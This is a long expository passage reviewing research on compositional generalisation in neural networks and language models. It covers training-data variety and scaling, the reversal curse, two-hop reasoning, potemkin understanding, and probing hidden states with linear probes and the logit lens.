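### Variety in the training data

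Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, asked what a network needs to recombine words when nobody builds that ability into its design or training. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two clauses. In commands with "and", one verb never occurs in the first clause during training but always occurs there in the test. In commands with "after", the same is true of the second clause. This tests a relaxed form of Hadley's strong systematicity.

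The researchers varied how evenly the eight verbs were distributed in the other clause. Entropy, the measure of variety used in the animal experiment described earlier, is 0 bits if only one verb occurs there and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if all eight are equally common. Each test had 7,056 commands.

A recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer all did better as entropy rose, from poor performance at 1 bit to good performance near 3 bits. Doubling the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the transformer, and making the networks larger also had little effect. A network designed to treat the verbs as interchangeable solved the task at every entropy level, so even the least varied data contained enough information for a learner with the right assumptions.

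The transformer's score seems to depend on whether each verb occurred in the clause at all during training, as well as on entropy. At 2 bits, it scored close to 100% when all eight verbs occurred there, even though one verb must have filled about 63% of the places. At the same entropy, it scored only about 80% when four verbs were equally common there and the other four never occurred.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports a similar result for pictures. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to name two features of an image, such as its colour and shape, while withholding some pairings. Training on more images of the same pairings did not help the networks with the missing ones, but training on more colours, shapes and pairings did. With enough variety, the networks came to represent an image as the sum of one vector for each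 feature, which is the additive format described in the previous section. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

They also prove that, if vectors add in this way, two pairings for each colour and each shape can be enough to work out all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 pairings for training and 80 for testing. Evans's structured learner needed 19 sentences for a grid of the same size.

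### Larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that size can help too. In their main experiments, each function is made by adding together a few small tables of weights in chosen proportions, and the network must compute the function's output from a description of which tables it contains. In some runs, they withheld up to 99.9% of the possible functions. Performance on the withheld functions improved as the number of functions and the size of the network grew.

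This is surprising because a larger network also has more room to store a list of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can handle every combination with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of parts, whereas a list would have to grow with the number of combinations. They can't prove that training will find the compact solution, but in their experiments it often did.

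It did so only if the training data connected the parts with one another. Suppose a network trains on the first five names in Evans's grid with the first five predicates, and on the other five names with the other five predicates. Its training data include all 20 words and 50 of the 100 sentences. But if each sentence vector is the sum of a name vector and a predicate vector, we can add (10, 10) to the vectors of the first five names and subtract it from those of the first five predicates without changing any of the training sentences. This changes every sentence that combines a name from one group with a predicate from the other, such as the first name with the tenth predicate. The training data therefore don't determine the vectors of the 50 missing sentences.

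Parts that occurred rarely in training also lowered performance, whereas a few very common parts did no harm.

*COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, found no significant difference on new combinations between networks with 1, 5 and 25 million weights. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot succeeded on 85.1% of untaught commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The robot was taught a third of the possible commands in each case, about 60 of 180 with the larger vocabulary and 16 of 48 with the smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a smaller vocabulary from that of fewer taught commands.

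For small networks, these studies partly answer Chalmers's question of whether a network would still become systematic in a different environment. Networks with ordinary designs can learn to handle new combinations, but whether they do depends heavily on how varied and well connected their training data are.

### How fast the need for data grows

As vocabulary grows, a learner that reuses parts should also need less additional data than one that doesn't. With three positions and ten possible words for each, there are 10³ = 1,000 sentences. If each word makes a fixed contribution that adds to the others, 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 well-chosen sentences determine the rest. Doubling the words for each position to 20 gives 8,000 sentences, of which the learner needs 58. Vegner and colleagues argue more generally that the data a systematic learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts,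 while the data an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially.

Real networks seem to fall between the two. Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training functions needed for good performance grew more slowly than the total number of functions. *-CFQ* (2020), which tested networks on translating questions into database queries, found that more data kept reducing errors on new combinations, although these remained difficult at every training size. Vegner and colleagues cite two less favourable results. Maya Okawa and colleagues (2023) found that the training an image generator needs to learn a new combination grows exponentially with the number of features that distinguish it from familiar ones. Jonathan Thomm and colleagues (2024) found that the training transformers need grows faster than proportionally on a task that combines simple procedures.

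However, Okawa's result is about the number of training steps, while the prediction is about how many different examples a learner needs. A network might need many passes through a few examples before it finds their common parts. Slow learning is therefore weaker evidence against structure than a need for nearly every combination would be.

### Whether language follows strict rules

Some researchers would say that these tests set the wrong standard, because natural language isn't fully rule-based. Lake and Baroni point out that it contains many patterns that algebraic rules do not easily explain. English speakers say "She gave the library a book", but many of them reject "She donated the library a book", so a learner who extended the pattern to every verb would make mistakes. "Good" contributes something different to "good knife" and "good friend", and the meaning of "kick the bucket" doesn't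 come from kicking or buckets. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that such exceptions exist. If these researchers are right, a network that generalises by similarity, and does so more confidently as it sees more examples, may be learning language sensibly.

This is a good reason not to demand 100% on every test, and it supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the modified subjects. It is a weaker defence of the failure on "jump", because SCAN has no exceptions and its training data show "twice" used with several other verbs. It also applies to sentences more than to thoughts. Someone who rejects "She donated the library a book" can still think that she donated a book to the library, and the generality constraint requires only the thought.

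### Models with unknown training text

Redhardt and colleagues also examined their networks' internal states to see what the networks had reused. In networks that handled new combinations well, a simple calculation on these states could recover which parts made up the function. In networks that failed, the deeper layers lacked this information even when the input had listed the parts explicitly. This is encouraging evidence of shared parts, although Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer that did not use the relevant variables on new combinations even though its states contained them.

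The design does not work for commercial chatbots, because outsiders can't withhold combinations from a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens. They usually can't find out what was in the training data either, so they can't tell whether a test combination is new to the model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves.

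Xu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need unseen combinations. They show a model 16 strings of four letters, each with a 4 by 4 pattern of dots and stars, and ask for a program that produces the right pattern for each string. Each position in the string has two possible letters and determines four of the 16 squares. A program that lists every case needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries, while one with a separate rule for each letter needs 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. The score runs from 0 for the full list to 100 for the compact program, with deductions for errors.

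OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the pattern, 57.1 when it controlled a block, 27.3 when it controlled a column and 0.7 when it controlled four scattered squares. The four versions are equally compositional, so the model's success depended on how easy the parts were to see in the text. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect program would only show that a model can state the rule, and the model might still produce the patterns some other way when it writes them out itself.

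## Questions put to trained models

Outside researchers can't search a chatbot's training text, but they can invent a person, such as the film director Daphne Barrington, and fine-tune the finished model (train it a little further) on sentences about her. Nobody had written about her before, so the model can't have seen the answers to questions about her.

The most useful questions are ones that a fluent model can still get wrong because they require it to use a concept outside the context where it learned it.

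### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented celebrities. For 30 of them, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for another 30 the description came first. For a further 30, the training data used both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Every fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

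The largest version of GPT-3 learned the facts but could use them only in the order in which they had appeared in training. When the name had come first, the model gave the right description 50.0% of the time but never gave the right name for a description. When the description had come first, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 0.1% of the time. In 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, models trained with the name first never gave the right name a significantly higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

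Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent in each of the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son when asked. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its privacy training may have discouraged some answers. But Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

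More text does not necessarily solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute it to how rarely most things are mentioned, so even a vast collection of text may give a fact in only one order. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned a more recent model, Google's Gemma-3 4B, in the ordinary way and got reversal scores near 0%, although the training data showed many other facts in both directions. That model is small, with four billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

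A reversal has to be valid, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, "Anna is tall" has no valid reversal, but "is the mother of" has an inverse, "is the child of".

Even a real reversal failure doesn't violate the generality constraint, because a thinker can entertain a thought without knowing whether it is true. A model that can't name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still understand the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" when someone supplies it. But the failure suggests that the model may not have a single idea of Mary Lee Pfeiffer that it uses both when she is the answer and when the question is about her.

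### Reversal as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers from scratch on relations such as "wife" and "husband". The training data included facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one. Wang and Sun then tested whether the networks could supply the missing direction.

In one version, every person had a single vector and no name. The networks scored between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means that the correct answer always ranked first. In another version, each person had a first name and a surname, both shared with other people, and accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%. So a transformer's design doesn't rule out reversal, but something goes wrong when the network has to get from names to people and back.

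Wang and Sun propose two causes. A transformer's early layers identify a person mentioned in the input, while its late layers prepare a person's name for the output, and ordinary training does little to make the two representations match. The network may therefore have one vector for Mary Stone as the subject of a question and an unrelated one for Mary Stone as the answer.

The other proposed cause is that learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another. Suppose a layer builds the vectors a and b for two people from the same stored columns of numbers, using the weights α for a and β for b. If one step of training adjusts the columns and the weights stay fixed, a changes by

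Δa = −η(α·α)g_a − η(α·β)g_b

Here η is the size of the step, and g_a and g_b are the directions in which changing a and b would increase the error fastest. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. The correction for b therefore has half the effect on a that a's own correction has. The network is likely to use overlapping weights for people with similar names, so training it on a fact about one Smith can alter what it has stored about another.

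To test this, Wang and Sun had networks predict a person's internal representation instead of the name. Reversal then worked much better, though less well in deeper networks and when more people shared each name. Adding a memory layer with a separate entry for each name improved reversal further. The memory layer didn't help a network that still predicted names, which suggests the mismatch between reading and answering is the main obstacle.

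This is good evidence about the small networks but only suggestive about chatbots. The repair also depended on the researchers giving the network the locations of its representations of people.

A model can also pass the reversal test without forming a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues raised Gemma's score on invented celebrities to 45.0% by hiding some words during fine-tuning and making the model fill them in. The score was 0% if the model never had to fill in the name that came first in the original fact.

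The hidden states for a fact and its reversal remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned the reversal as a second entry, though they allow that their classifier could have missed a more complicated connection. In Evans's terms, adding an entry to a list can correct a model's failure on a reversed fact.

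### Why a fact in the prompt is easy to reverse

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the sentences about the invented celebrities. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model got nearly every reversal right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce.

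Attention explains most of the difference. If the prompt contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model has hidden states for both names. It can match "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the question to the earlier mention and retrieve "Tom Cruise" from the same sentence. After fine-tuning, only a change in the weights remains. Training made that change because it helped to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from "Tom Cruise", and nothing required it to help with the reverse prediction.

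*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that stores forward and reversed facts in separate blocks of one table of weights. The paper proves that training on forward facts alone leaves the block for reversed facts at zero.

Fine-tuning does somewhat better when the new facts belong to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues invented words for 110 kinds of animals and objects and trained the model on many connected statements about them. The model then got reversed versions of some statements right more often than chance. They suspect that it relied on related facts instead of reversing the statements. Someone who has read that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, can associate eagles with birds because of the wings.

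### Joining two facts without writing the middle step

A two-hop question needs two facts rather than the one used in a reversal. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a test that uses invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model must then name the city where Russ's spouse was born, without writing anything before the answer.

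Balesni and colleagues made up 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The last three settings in the table used only Llama.

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop answers without a written middle step |
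|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | chance level |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt | above chance |
| One invented, one from the original training | about 20% correct |

The models in the first row failed even though they recalled each fact perfectly and answered well when they could write out the steps. Looking up the facts in the wrong order doesn't seem to explain the failure. If the layers that store Hay's birthplace come before the layers that identify Hay as Russ's wife, the model identifies her too late to look up her birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by chance. Forcing the first facts into earlier layers didn't help either, nor did rewarding the model for having a hidden state that resembled "Hay" at the right moment.

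Success with facts from one document is weak evidence of recombination. "Russ" and "Showing" occur near each other in that document, so the model can learn to link them directly, without going through Hay.

The last row is much better evidence. The models learned, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator, which they could know only from their original training. No document connected the person to the creator. The models answered about 65% of the direct questions about the real things, so if they had combined the facts perfectly, they would have scored roughly the same on the combined questions. They scored about a third of that. Llama 3 8B can therefore join two separately learned facts in this setting, but unreliably.

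Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the middle term. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as a starting point, and the two representations may not match. Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse is very similar. The mismatch might also explain why Scala worked better than Hay, since Scala had already appeared many times in both positions, but nobody has tested this.

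Two-hop questions can be hard even when the prompt contains all the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three birth years and lists who shares a birth year with whom. The model must then give a year that it can find only by following one of these links. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Smaller models did no better than guessing.

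The best commercial models can now take more than two steps internally. In *Think Fast* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on problems with five and six hops, without written reasoning. The complete failure with two invented facts is a narrower result about models from 2024. With real facts, models can often answer both simple questions but miss the combined one. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that this gap is smaller in reasoning models but still present.

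### Correct definitions, failed applications

A model may also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin with how we test people. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions expose the mistake. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone if any human interpretation of the concept that gets them all right is also correct everywhere else. Getting the keystone right doesn't show that a model understands the concept if the model can misunderstand it in ways that people don't. They call it potemkin understanding when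 a model gets the keystone right but still has the concept wrong.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of whether seven models could use concepts they had correctly defined. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, which the models defined correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got about 27% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, where guessing would give 50%. They also failed 40% of the time at both producing examples and editing them.

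The researchers then asked each model to judge examples it had produced. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than chance, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. A person with a consistent but mistaken idea of a haiku would agree with her own examples, so a slightly wrong rule doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's score.

These results bear on Evans's demand that a belief be able to serve many projects. If a model used the same internal component to define "slant rhyme" and to recognise one, then a model that succeeded at the first task should usually succeed at the second. But applying a concept also takes other skills. A model that receives words as tokens has no direct access to their sounds, so it may fail to write a rhyme for that reason. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

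### What the failures have in common

A model that fails these tests probably still has the concepts "mother" and "married", since models apply them correctly to new people when the facts are in the prompt. It is more plausible that the model lacks concepts of the invented individuals. If it has one state for reading about Hay and an unrelated one for naming her, it arguably has no single idea of Hay, and so does not meet the first condition for representational recombination, a shared part, in her case.

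The reversal curse looks more like a problem of retrieval. A printed phone book has the same limitation, because it is easy to find a number from a name but very hard to find a name from a number. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the model showed no sign of even partial retrieval, since the right name was no more likely than any other.

A limit on how much a model can do in one pass through its layers would explain why writing out the middle step helps with two-hop questions. It wouldn't explain the reversal curse, which involves only one step. If there is such a limit, it isn't fixed at one hop, given the results for Scala and for Opus 4.7.

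People have similar lapses. Many of us can say which letter comes after Q faster than which comes before it, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall memorised sequences less well in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in models. A student can also define the sunk-cost fallacy and fail to notice it in her own decision to finish a dull book. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't test people on the same questions.

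A failure would count against a model if it remained when the facts were in the prompt and the model lacked no other skill the task required. The reversal curse is not such a failure, and it isn't clear how many of the potemkin cases are.

### Whether written reasoning counts

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Asked where Russ's spouse was born, such a model first writes that Russ is married to Hay. It then reads "Hay" as input, with the same input vector as in every other sentence about her, and only has to recall where she was born. The mismatch between Hay as an answer and Hay as a starting point therefore no longer matters.

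There is a good case for crediting the model itself with this. Block's Jones only passed moves between two grandmasters, but here the model supplies both facts and selects which to write down. We credit someone with multiplying two large numbers even if they need paper. The generality constraint specifies which thoughts a thinker must be able to have, but doesn't limit how many steps it may take to reach them. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such models do a kind of reasoning, though not a human-like one, and compares it to the fast, experience-based thinking people often rely on.

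The objection is that the model combines the parts as words. Suppose we give the printing program one table of spouses and another of birthplaces. It looks up Russ in the first table, prints "Hay", reads that word back and finds "Showing" in the second table. With 243 entries in each table, it would answer all 243 test questions correctly and still have no thoughts about Hay. So an answer that depends on a written middle step can show that a model reuses a word without showing that it reuses an idea.

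Writing out its reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee that a model applies a concept consistently. In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 agreed with its own examples more often than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The two did about equally well at producing examples, but R1 failed 52% of the editing questions, compared with 36% for V3.

On balance, written reasoning should count as part of what a model can do, since the constraint is about abilities and the model does the writing. But it is poor evidence that the model's representations recombine, because the written text can join two facts that a shared component would otherwise have to join. The text may not even join them, since Balesni and colleagues cite research showing that written steps don't always reflect what led a model to its answer. One check is to change "Hay" to another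 name in the written reasoning before the model continues. If the model still answers "Showing", the written step didn't join the two facts. If it gives the other person's birthplace, the written name did affect the answer, and the remaining question is how the model's hidden states process that name.

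## Reading the parts of a thought from hidden states

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its hidden states while it processes "Anna is tall" and try to work out from those states, rather than from the model's output, who the sentence is about and what it attributes to her. If the same calculation recovers "tall" from sentences about Anna, Boris and Clara, the states for those sentences may have a part in common.

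### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish being tall from being hungry. She runs the model on many sentences about each and records one hidden state per sentence, always from the same layer. She uses the state at the full stop, which can contain information about "tall" only if attention has carried it there. The state at the word "tall" would be a poor choice because the model computes it starting from that word's input vector.

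She then trains a probe, a small classifier that computes a score from the hidden state h:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), that the sentence is about being tall. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model's own weights do not change.

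The vectors in this table are sums of a name and a predicate.

| | tall = (3, 0) | hungry = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna = (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Boris = (2, 2) | (5, 2) | (2, 5) |

A probe with the weights (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the second number from the first. It gives both "tall" sentences a score of 3, which converts to a probability of 0.95, and both "hungry" sentences a score of −3, which converts to 0.05.

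The probe is linear, meaning its score is only a weighted sum. A more powerful classifier might compute something that the model never did, so its success would be harder to interpret. The model's next layer could also compute a weighted sum in one step.

### Testing a probe on new combinations

Even a linear probe can memorise its training data. With 768 weights and a constant, it can reproduce any labelling of up to 769 hidden states, unless the states happen to be affinely dependent (for example, if three lie on one line). It could therefore learn random labels for all 100 sentences in Evans's grid, so a perfect score on its training sentences doesn't show that the hidden states encode the parts of a thought.

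Researchers normally test a probe on new examples, but for recombination it matters how the examples are new. Suppose a researcher puts each of the 100 sentences into 50 different paragraphs, trains the probe on 40 of them and tests it on the other ten. The probe could pass even if the model had only list-like competence, because the model could have 100 unrelated states, each varying a little with the paragraph, and the probe could learn the right label for each one.

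To test recombination, a researcher must train a probe to detect a concept in some combinations and then test it on others. For example, the researcher could train it on "Anna is tall" and "Anna is hungry", then test it on the same sentences about Boris. The probe passes this test with the vectors in the table. If we swap Boris's two vectors, so that "Boris is tall" is (2, 5), the same probe gets both of his sentences wrong. If every sentence had an unrelated state, the probe would on average do no better than guessing.

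*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of design to study networks trained on an artificial grammar. The researchers fit a probe on sequences that use only the rules kept in fine-tuning, then test it on sequences in which one part uses a deleted rule for the same symbol. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the symbol and does so in the same way under both sets of rules. A test of Evans's grid would vary the names instead of the rules.

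*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind on image models, with probes trained on 10% of all combinations of features and tested on combinations outside that 10%. One set of images varies in shape, orientation, horizontal and vertical position, size and colour, and each feature has its own probe. The probes did better on new combinations when a model's vectors were closer to sums with one part for each feature.

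Redhardt and colleagues also used a linear probe to recover the parts of a function, and they tested it on withheld combinations. They measured its success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the hardest version, the network had to infer a function's parts from examples of the function's inputs and outputs. A linear probe on the examples themselves had an R² of −0.23, worse than guessing the average, while one on the network's third layer had an R² of 0.90. The network must therefore have computed the parts and put them into a form that later layers could easily use.

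A probe can succeed even when a sentence's hidden state is not the sum of a vector for its subject and a vector for its predicate. If "Boris is tall" were (9, 0) in the table, the probe would still classify it correctly, with a score of 9. But changing "hungry" to "tall" would add (7, −5) for Boris and (3, −3) for Anna, so no single vector would make the change for both. *BEYOND DECODABILITY* reports that image models trained from scratch often had features that a linear probe could read but lacked the additive structure needed for new combinations.

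A probe for tallness also doesn't identify who is tall when a text mentions both Anna and Boris. To keep track of who is tall, a model needs some form of binding, such as the "binding vectors" that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) found in large language models.

### The logit lens

Another method uses the model's own vocabulary instead of a trained classifier. A language model normally converts only its final hidden state into scores for all the tokens it could write next. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If u_w is the output vector for the token w, its score at that layer is roughly

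s_w = u_w·h

The researcher then ranks the tokens by score. If "cold" ranks first at layer 15, the model would have written "cold" had the remaining layers added nothing. The method works as well as it does because each layer adds its results to the state it receives, so the middle layers' states tend to have a similar format to the final one.

The logit lens can't memorise labels, because it isn't trained on any. But it detects only information in the form that the model uses to output a token. A model could represent the film director Martin Scorsese in some other form, and then the token "Martin" would not appear near the top of the lens's list of tokens.

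### Two-step tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to study how models get from one fact to another. All 18 of their tasks have the form g(f(x)), which means applying f to x and then g to the result. In one task, f gives the opposite of an English word and g translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, f gives a film's director and g gives the director's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Scorsese and then to 1942. Other tasks involve arithmetic, such as adding 10 and doubling the result. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new x.

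They first measured the compositionality gap, which is the percentage of cases in which a model gets the combined task wrong, out of those in which it gets both steps right when asked about them separately. The figures below cover four tasks with 100 cases each.

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion weights | 74% → 49% |
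| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap did not shrink between the versions of Llama 3 with 70 and 405 billion weights. The reasoning models could use up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, so o4-mini's 18% doesn't show how well it combines facts without writing anything down.

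Part of the gap comes from having to infer the task. When the prompt also included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap narrowed faster as model size increased, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. A model that fails without the instruction may be able to take both steps but fail to infer that the task requires them.

### Correct answers with and without a middle step

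Khandelwal and Pavlick then applied the logit lens to every token of the question at each layer of the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and noted how high the middle answer ranked. They scored this by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, ½ for second and 1/100 for hundredth.

When the model had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite rose towards the top in the middle layers, and then the Spanish word replaced it. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director's name was visible before the year appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing. In 82% of cases, the intermediate answer's best score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most cases clearly showed one pattern or the other. Even very similar tasks could differ. In the arithmetic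 tasks, whether an intermediate answer appeared depended partly on whether the model had to add 10 or 100.

The model gave correct answers in both ways. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly correlated with how visible the middle step was (r² = 0.22, meaning that a straight line accounts for 22% of the variation). The middle step was often visible even when the final answer was wrong. A researcher could not have told from the correct answers alone which kind of processing produced them, just as Evans's two speakers could agree on all 100 sentences but differ in their underlying states.

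The evidence for direct processing is weaker than the evidence for compositional processing, because it rests on failing to find the middle answer in the hidden states. With the logit lens, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of that answer, which for a director is usually all or part of a first name. They therefore also tried copying a hidden state into another run of the model, whose prompt repeated random tokens in pairs, so that the model would output whatever token the copied state represented. The results were similar, but this method also relies on finding a word, so the model could still have represented the director in a form that neither method detects.

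### Why some tasks leave no trace

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model can skip the middle step if a simple shift takes it from the question to the answer. For each task, they looked for one vector t that could be added to the input vector of any x to give approximately the output vector of its answer:

e(x) + t ≈ u(g(f(x)))

Here e(x) is the average input vector of the tokens in x, and u is the output vector of the answer's first token. This is the same kind of arithmetic that gets from "king" to "queen" with Word2Vec vectors. They fitted t on 100 cases and tested it on the rest.

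The trace of a middle step was weaker on tasks where a single vector worked better, with an r² of 0.65. Four other models gave similar results. The link is still far from established, because r² fell to 0.30 with the second method of reading hidden states, and the result for Llama rests on only 12 of the 18 tasks. Llama got too few answers right on the other six, and three of the 12 involve translating opposites.

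A single vector might also do well on the film task without capturing anything about who directed what. Most directors in the data were probably born within the same hundred years or so, and the output vectors for those years may be similar. If so, a vector that took every film to roughly the average year would score well.

Direct processing of this kind would use the same vector t for every film, so it would not be a list, but it would have no separate part for "the director of". A model that first represents the director can reuse that step to find where the director was born, but a model that goes straight from films to years of birth has no such step to reuse. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect compositional processing to cope better with new combinations for this reason, but they didn't test this.

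The researchers tested whether the middle step affects the answer. Suppose the model is translating the opposite of "tall" into Spanish. In a separate run, it translates the opposite of "hot" into German, and the researchers copy the hidden state in which "cold" is most visible into the Spanish run. In tests like this, the original Spanish answer became much less likely, and the Spanish word for the other opposite ("frío" in this example) became more likely. So the represented opposite influences the answer, and the model can use it in both languages. But the German answer ("kalt") also became more likely by about the same amount, so the copied state contained more than the opposite. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies.

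This is good evidence that a model can reuse a middle step, at least in one family of tasks, but it isn't yet evidence about the generality constraint, because composing functions is different from joining a subject to a predicate. In g(f(x)), each result can replace the one before. The model can discard the film once it has found the director, and the director once it has found the year. But to represent the thought that Anna is tall, the model has to keep Anna and tallness together, without replacing either.

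Gottlob Frege treated "is tall" as a function too, one that returns "true" for Anna if she is tall and "false" if she isn't. But a model that computed only the value "true" would have no information about Anna or tallness. And since one can entertain a thought without knowing whether it is true, a model might need to represent the thought without computing any value.

### Adjectives and nouns

Phrases such as "red car" are closer to what the constraint requires, because the adjective and the noun both contribute to the phrase's meaning. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared 12 models' answers about such phrases with what probes could read from the models' hidden states.

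They used three tests:

- In AddOne, the model decides whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. If a runner set a new record, she set a record, but if the police arrested an alleged thief, it doesn't follow that they arrested a thief.
- PLANE tests inferences from a narrower category to a broader one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb contains 45 sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to recognise that "trenchcoat" is closer in meaning to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

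Scores varied widely. On AddOne, Llama 2 with seven billion weights scored 78.0 out of 100, but 18.0 after further training to follow instructions. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. CompComb scores ranged from 45% to 96%.

Some of these scores probably reflect how the models answered more than what they had represented. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets this weighted F1 score when half the correct answers are "yes". Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, the highest score on that test. A model that always gave the more common answer would score about the same if that answer were correct for 85% of the questions. So even the best AddOne scores may not show any understanding of adjectives.

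For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states from every fifth layer. For CompComb, they compared the vectors for the three words directly. The results were consistently above chance and varied much less between models than the models' answers did. The signals for AddOne and PLANE were usually strongest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but don't always use it in their answers.

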